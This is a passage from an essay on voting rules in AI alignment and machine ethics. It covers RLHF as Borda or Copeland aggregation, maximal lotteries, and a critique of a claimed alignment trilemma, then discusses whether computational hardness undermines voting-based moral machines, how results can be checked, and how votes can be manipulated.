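- Against c, the average is 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.

No option beats the lottery on average, so no mixture of options can either. For m options, the lottery can be found in polynomial time by solving one linear program with m probabilities and m conditions like these. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. The inferior copy a′ that made option a the Borda winner gets probability 0 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. However, near-copies can change a maximal lottery if people disagree about which version is better.

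Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models, which have too many possible responses to list in a linear program. It treats training as a game in which two models answer the same prompt, and the one whose response people are more likely to prefer wins. The goal is a model that no opponent beats on average. In practice, the model approaches this goal gradually by training against versions of itself.

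Another argument for maximal lotteries concerns how much people benefit. Comparisons show which response a person prefers but not by how much, so any rule based on them may choose a response with a low average value. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the rule's choice. Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Paul Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let η measure how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. When η is large, a maximal lottery has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no rule can guarantee less if each annotator makes only one comparison. The Borda winner, which RLHF chooses if nothing keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, can have a distortion of about η or more.

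This limit comes from missing information, so more computing power would not remove it. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. People's choices between the two split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

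### Systems that aggregate moral judgments

Some systems run an explicit vote on moral or political questions. Ge and colleagues mention two that predict each person's complete ranking from a few comparisons and then apply a voting rule. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built the first in 2018 from the Moral Machine answers of 1.3 million people. Their system has three steps:

1. Learn a set of weights for each voter, which score an accident's outcome by features such as the number and ages of the people who would die.
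2. Average all the voters' weights into one set.
3. When a decision arises, score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest.

The third step computes one sum per outcome, however many people voted. To justify it, Noothigattu and colleagues introduce a condition called swap-dominance. Option x swap-dominates option y if every ranking with x above y is at least as common as the same ranking with x and y exchanged. They treat the average weights as a model that generates a profile of rankings, and prove that the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others in that profile. Borda, Copeland and several other rules then select that option, so the designer does not have to decide among those rules.

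Kemeny's rule would choose it too. If x swap-dominates y, at least half of the generated rankings put x above y, so, apart from ties, the majorities follow the order of the scores and cannot form a cycle. But majorities among the real voters may form cycles, which the second step removes by averaging. Most of the aggregation happens in that step, and it needs a common scale, which philosophers find hard to justify for moral theories. Here the scale comes from the statistical model, in which people who answer more consistently have larger weights and therefore more influence on the average.

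The second system, WeBuildAI, helps a food charity in Pittsburgh decide which organizations should receive donated food. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described it in 2019. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as short journeys or greater need. For every donation, these models rank the possible recipients, the Borda rule combines the rankings, and a human dispatcher sees the top recommendations.

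The designers had a reason other than speed to use the Borda rule, which is that the votes are predictions and some will be wrong. In 2019, Anson Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda rule is robust to random prediction errors, while rules that always follow consistent majorities are not. A few wrong predictions can reverse a narrow majority, and such a rule must then change its ranking. A Borda score adds up many comparisons, so independent errors tend to cancel out. Kemeny's rule lacks this robustness, even when a program can compute it exactly.

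The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is designed to find common ground in political discussions. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method selects one. The participants then criticize it, and the system repeats the process with their comments. Kemeny's rule would have been just as practical with so few drafts and participants, since a program would have only 24 rankings to check for votes of the size that Nasipuri and colleagues used.

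| System or proposal | Rule | How a program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on individual choices | Borda, if rewards are unrestricted | Minimizes a convex loss |
| RLHF on majority labels | Copeland, if rewards are unrestricted | Minimizes a convex loss |
| Leximax Copeland | Copeland, limited to linear rewards | Solves many small linear programs |
| Linear Kemeny | Kemeny, limited to linear rewards | Searches the possible rankings; NP-hard in general |
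| Nash learning | Maximal lottery | Solves one linear program for a finite list; otherwise trains against itself |
| Moral Machine system | Highest score under the average weights | Adds up one weighted sum per option |
| WeBuildAI | Borda | Adds up points |
| Habermas Machine | Schulze | Compares chains of majorities |

### A claimed trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, run in polynomial time and withstand manipulation or changing conditions. They call this the "Alignment Trilemma". They claim to prove that a system that represents diverse values and withstands such disruptions needs a number of operations that grows like 2ᵈ, where d is the dimension of the context. In their view, current systems give up representativeness by relying on a few thousand similar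 annotators.

Sahoo and colleagues do not give a proof. They define the three properties, give what they call an informal statement of the trilemma, and describe possible trade-offs. Their main formula uses an undefined quantity, κ. It also has n, apparently the population size, in the denominator, so the bound falls as more people are included. But elsewhere they say that the number of samples must rise in proportion to the population. They call one part of the problem NP-hard but give no reduction. They themselves refer to "complexity sketches" in their section on limitations.

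The definitions do not support the claim either. They count a system as representative if its estimate of the average value people place on its behaviour is close to the true average. If values range from 0 to 1, a survey of about 18,400 randomly chosen people is enough to estimate the average for one way of behaving to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues say that global representation takes 10 to 100 million samples. Comparing many possible behaviours would require a larger survey, but its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of behaviours.

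An average is also a poor measure of diversity, since a system can estimate it accurately and still ignore every minority. A machine that gave the same bland reply to every prompt could satisfy all three definitions if people valued that reply enough to meet the paper's minimum standard under most conditions.

The trade-offs may still be real. Annotators for RLHF are often unrepresentative, and collecting more varied judgments costs more and may give manipulators more opportunities. But proving a theorem about these trade-offs would require a stricter definition of representativeness. If representing people meant minimizing pairwise disagreements with them, the task would be to compute Kemeny's rule, which is NP-hard even without any requirement of robustness. Tractability would then conflict with that particular definition, and a designer who accepted Borda scores or maximal lotteries as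 representative would avoid the conflict.

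## Does hardness count against ethics by voting?

Several writers argue that limits on computation prevent machines from being fully ethical. Applied to voting, the argument has three premises:

1. A machine has to act before some deadline.
2. The right way to combine moral theories or stakeholders' judgments is an intractable rule, meaning one that no polynomial-time algorithm computes.
3. A machine cannot compute an intractable rule before the deadline.

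If all three are true, a machine that has to decide by voting cannot always do what the right rule selects.

### Where the argument comes from

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a test for evaluating an action under each of three ethical positions and analysed how long the tests take. The test for hedonism was easier than those for consequentialism and deontology, which were equally hard. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) reports that Reynolds found the two harder tests to take exponential time in the worst case, whereas Lindner and colleagues later found that one form of deontology takes only linear time. Such results evidently depend on how a researcher turns a theory into a computational problem.

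Brundage argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that building ethics into machines may make good behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it, partly because computers have limited resources. Stenseke (2024) went further, concluding from a survey of hardness results that "perfect moral machines are impossible" if P ≠ NP.

Stenseke also proposed the Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that moral behaviour and reasoning are limited to what agents can feasibly compute. If the thesis is used as a standard for moral theories, philosophers may need to revise a theory that is meant to guide an agent but requires solving problems the agent cannot solve. Kemeny's rule can meet this standard despite its hardness, because the formal version of the thesis allows any fixed-parameter tractable problem whose parameter is small. For Kemeny's rule, this condition holds when the list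 of options is short.

In computational social choice, Faliszewski and colleagues credit Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick with the insight that a voting rule will not be useful in practice if computing its winners is intractable, however good its mathematical properties are.

### Hard theories and easy sums

Stenseke's hardness results mostly concern what an agent must do before any vote, such as predicting effects, comparing plans and anticipating what others will do. The survey's few results on combining verdicts are encouraging. In one problem, an agent scores each action on several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and adds up the scores. This takes time proportional to the number of actions times the number of values. In another, a version of the golden rule, the agent checks each action against the preferences of everyone affected. With 30 actions and 1,000 people who have ten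 preferences each, that is 300,000 checks.

Stenseke only briefly mentions turning individual preferences into collective ones, citing Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem says that with three or more options, no rule can turn every profile into a complete ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it has no dictator, and its order for any two options depends only on how voters order those two. The theorem limits which properties a rule can have, and it would hold even for an infinitely fast computer. It also does not separate easy rules from hard ones, since the Borda rule, which is easy to compute, and Kemeny's rule, which is hard, both break the third condition. In the 20-voter example, the Borda rule puts b above a, but if c drops out, a beats b by 13 to 7. Kemeny's rule puts a above c, but if b drops out, c beats a by 12 to 8.

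The difficulty the survey describes therefore applies as much to a machine that follows a single theory as to one that lets several theories vote. Voting adds serious difficulty only if the designers choose a rule that is hard to compute and the list of options is long.

### Deciding in advance

Stenseke and Balkenius give the examples of self-driving vehicles avoiding collisions and robotic surgeons treating patients in critical care. Many other decisions, such as choosing a hospital's policy for allocating beds, can wait. Even for urgent decisions, a machine can do much of the computation beforehand.

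Stenseke and Balkenius tested this idea with simulated agents that faced the same ten situations repeatedly. Each action had a value between −40 and 40, which an agent could discover only by trying the action. One algorithm tried every action and then compared all the recorded values whenever a situation came up again. A second also tried every action but saved the best one as a rule, which gave equally good results with a twentieth of the computation. A third repeated any action with a positive value. It was much faster than the first algorithm but produced worse outcomes. The first two methods are suitable only if no action is disastrous, because the agent has to try every action.

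A voting machine can prepare for emergencies without trying out any actions. For 20 actions, the dynamic program for Kemeny's rule takes about a tenth of a second to fill a table with the Kemeny winner for every shortlist drawn from them. In an emergency, the machine only has to look up the answer. This works only if the credences stay the same and each theory's ranking does not depend on the details of the emergency. If a theory ranks braking above swerving only on dry roads, the machine needs a separate table for icy ones.

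The third premise is therefore false for short lists of options, even without preparation. It may be true when there are hundreds and little time, although solvers handle many votes of that size.

### Is the right rule a hard one?

The best argument for Kemeny's rule is Young and Levenglick's proof that no other rule for choosing rankings meets their three conditions. But a machine that has to act needs one option, and Kemeny's rule loses the consistency condition when we look only at winners. Suppose stakeholders at two hospitals vote on the same three options:

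| Ranking | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 16 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 14 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 10 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 16 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 15 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 15 |

The first hospital has the same proportions as the 20-voter example, so its Kemeny ranking is a, b, c. The second has a cycle in the opposite direction, and its Kemeny ranking is a, c, b. Option a wins at both hospitals. But if they pool their votes, b beats a by 44 to 42 and beats c by 45 to 41, so b is the Condorcet winner and Kemeny's rule must rank it first. This does not contradict Young and Levenglick, because the two hospitals' full rankings differ.

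Under the Borda rule, an option with the highest score in each group always has the highest total. A designer who cares about consistency and needs only one action therefore has a reason to prefer this rule, which is easy to compute. The Schulze and River methods are also easy to compute, and a designer who cares more about majorities can use either.

The second premise is more plausible if the machine needs a complete ranking, for example to publish a priority list of patients. Nobody has shown that, for choosing a single action, a hard rule is better justified than all the easy ones.

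### A standard of rightness or a decision procedure?

Someone who still thinks Kemeny's rule is right can say that it is a standard of rightness, which determines which choice is correct, and not a decision procedure, which is a method for making the choice. Stenseke notes that many consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes but recommend following rules, because agents who try to calculate outcomes are biased and lack time and information. Similarly, Kemeny's rule could define the correct answer while the machine runs a faster rule that usually agrees with it. Designers could measure how often the two rules agree on votes small enough to solve exactly.

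This reply works less well for voting than for utilitarianism. A utilitarian can say that one outcome contains more happiness than another even if nobody has calculated the totals. But philosophers propose voting among theories because an agent cannot find out which theory is right and needs to act anyway. If the agent cannot apply the voting rule either, it needs another rule for deciding what to do.

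When the voters are people, the procedure can also be part of what makes the result acceptable. If stakeholders agreed to be bound by Kemeny's rule, their agreement does not extend to another rule just because it usually gives the same answer.

### Speed as a reason

Stenseke and Balkenius suggest that an agent may have reasons to commit to a strategy because of a dilemma's computational complexity, "and not due to moral reasons". But computational and moral reasons are hard to separate when the strategy affects the outcome. In the 20-voter example, switching from Kemeny's rule to the Borda rule changes the winner from a to b, although 13 voters prefer a to b. Those voters can fairly ask for a better reason for the switch than a shorter running time.

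Speed can be part of a moral justification, since a patient may die while a program searches for the best ranking. The designers then have to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from sometimes choosing a different option. Stenseke similarly notes that somebody has to define how far from the optimum an approximation can acceptably be, and that the answer may vary from case to case. An approximation is in effect a new voting rule, so it needs its own defence.

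It would be more honest to start with the rules that are fast enough for the task, choose among them for their properties, and defend the choice openly. A designer who uses the Borda rule should argue for it on its merits instead of presenting it as the closest substitute for Kemeny's rule that is fast enough to compute.

### Limited people and limited machines

People face these limits too, so if intractability ruled out ethical machines, it would also rule out ethical people. No committee could work out the Kemeny ranking of a hundred proposals by hand, but we do not conclude that committees cannot make ethical decisions. Stenseke draws on a hypothesis in cognitive science that human thinking can solve only tractable problems.

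However, designers choose a machine's hardware, deadlines and often its list of options, whereas people have no say in how fast they think. Stenseke suggests using the Moral Tractability Thesis to tell whether an agent acted badly because it lacked time, memory or knowledge. If a machine lacked time, its designers may be at fault.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, use such limits to explain why different ethical theories exist. They describe moral reasoning in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth, b, is the number of people, groups or other entities an agent distinguishes, plus the number of interactions between them that it models. Depth, H, is the number of steps into the future it considers. In their simplest model, the cost is

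αb + βbHᵖ

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. An agent with a fixed budget must trade one for the other. If the first term is small, doubling the breadth halves the affordable depth when p is 1 and reduces it by about 29% when p is 2.

Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as strategies that suit different situations. Utilitarianism covers many people in moderate depth, while contractualism covers a few people's objections in great depth. Deontology saves effort by ruling out some actions before the search begins. Virtue ethics relies on trained dispositions and requires no calculation at the time of action. Kanwal and colleagues admit that these descriptions are caricatures.

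Their worked example is a platform that wants to reduce polarization among two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two pairs. Sanctions reduce polarization immediately but cause resentment that spreads through the network. The table gives the total value of two policies, where higher is better:

| Steps considered | Sanction only the extremists | Also sanction the connector |
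|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, which is worse in the long run. Any planner that treats the connector and the extremists as one group makes the same mistake, no matter how far ahead it looks, because it has to sanction all three or none.

If theories are approximations of one moral standard, each theory's ranking is an estimate that may contain errors. This would make Condorcet's evidential argument for Kemeny's rule more relevant to moral theories. But that argument assumes independent errors, and theories with similar limits will tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, three theories that covered only two steps ahead would outvote one that covered ten, and all three would be wrong. A machine would do better to give more weight to the theory best suited to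 the situation.

The assumption of a single standard is also a problem. Kanwal and colleagues define this standard as a discounted sum of welfare over individuals and their relationships. In their model, utilitarianism maximizes a shortened version of this sum, but contractualism maximizes the total for whoever fares worst, which is a different goal. They say they are not arguing for any ethical theory, but they treat as settled the question a morally uncertain agent is unsure about. Their framework is more useful for explaining why people who share a goal disagree than for choosing between theories with different goals.

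Kanwal and colleagues also write that eliciting and coordinating preferences "quickly becomes intractable as the number of stakeholders grows". This is misleading for the voting rules that are hard to compute. Peters and Madarasi each proved in 2026 that Kemeny's rule is hard to compute even with three voters if there are many options. But with ten options a program can handle a million ballots, because extra voters only lengthen the initial count. If each person submits one ranking, the information to collect also grows only in proportion to the number of people.

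### Checking the announced winner

A person who loses out because of a machine's decision may want to check that the machine followed its voting rule. This is easy under the Borda rule, but there is in general no short proof that a Kemeny ranking is optimal, unless NP = coNP.

Many particular votes still have short proofs that a ranking has the fewest possible disagreements. In the 20-voter example, every ranking must disagree with at least the minority on each pair, which gives 7 + 5 + 8 = 20 disagreements. Every ranking must also override at least one majority in the cycle, and because the smallest margin is 4, this adds at least 4 more. So no ranking can have fewer than 24 disagreements, and a, b, c has exactly 24.

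A solver can extend this method to larger votes by listing many cycles and assigning an amount to each, so that the amounts for cycles through any one majority never add up to more than its margin. The sum of these amounts, plus the unavoidable disagreements, is a lower limit on the total disagreement of any ranking. If the announced ranking's total equals this limit, the list of cycles proves that no ranking has a lower total, and anyone can check the proof quickly. If the total is higher than the limit, the solver can split the problem into cases, such as "x is above y" and "y is above x", and give a separate proof for each. The number of cases may grow exponentially, so the complete certificate can be enormous, but a small independent program can check it line by line, so critics don't have to trust the solver. With 20 options or fewer, a certificate is unnecessary because a critic can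 repeat the calculation on a laptop.

Lack of access to the votes is often a greater obstacle to checking a result than computation is. Even a Borda total can't be checked without the stakeholders' ballots or, when moral theories are the voters, each theory's ranking and the credence in it. A company may keep these secret, and stakeholders may want their ballots to stay private.

A certificate also may not explain much to the person affected. It proves that no other ranking has fewer disagreements, which is a fact about the whole profile. River's answer to an objection is easier to understand. It is a chain of larger majorities leading from the winner to the losing option.

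### Does hardness prevent manipulation?

Hardness might even be useful. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more options can win, every rule that always picks a single winner either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Faliszewski and colleagues describe how Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick responded by looking for rules under which finding a successful lie takes too much computation.

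Using hardness to deter manipulation requires a voting rule whose winner is easy to compute but which is hard to manipulate. Kemeny's rule doesn't meet this requirement, because its winner is hard to compute for the machine as well as for the manipulator. Stenseke discusses a case in which limited resources improve behaviour. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they lack the memory to count the rounds. But both players share that limit, while a manipulator may have a faster computer than the machine running the vote.

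Worst-case hardness is also weak protection because it guarantees only that some profiles are difficult to manipulate. In the 20-voter example, the seven voters who rank the options b, c, a get their last choice under Kemeny's rule. If four of them pretend to prefer c to b, the margin for b over c shrinks from 10 to 2. That majority is now the weakest in the cycle, so Kemeny's rule overrides it and returns the ranking c, a, b. The four voters now get their second choice, and they could find this lie by trying a few ballots.

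A manipulator may not need an exact calculation either. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) discusses plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. If a voter does not know the other ballots, weighing every way they might turn out is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. But a cautious voter who considers only the worst case has a much easier problem. The paper also suggests calculating upper and lower limits on a lie's expected benefit, which are sometimes enough to decide whether to lie. A manipulator can also accept some risk of failure, especially if a failed attempt would do them little harm.

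Strategic voting is not a concern when the voters are moral theories, but a designer can still influence the result by choosing the theories, credences and options. Faliszewski and colleagues use the term "control" for changing a result by adding, removing or dividing up voters or options. Slow computation offers little protection, because a designer has months to experiment before releasing a machine. A dishonest designer could also take the table that lets the machine look up the Kemeny winner for any shortlist of 20 actions and use it to find shortlists that produce the winner they want. A better safeguard is to require designers to publish how they will choose the options and credences before anyone runs the vote.
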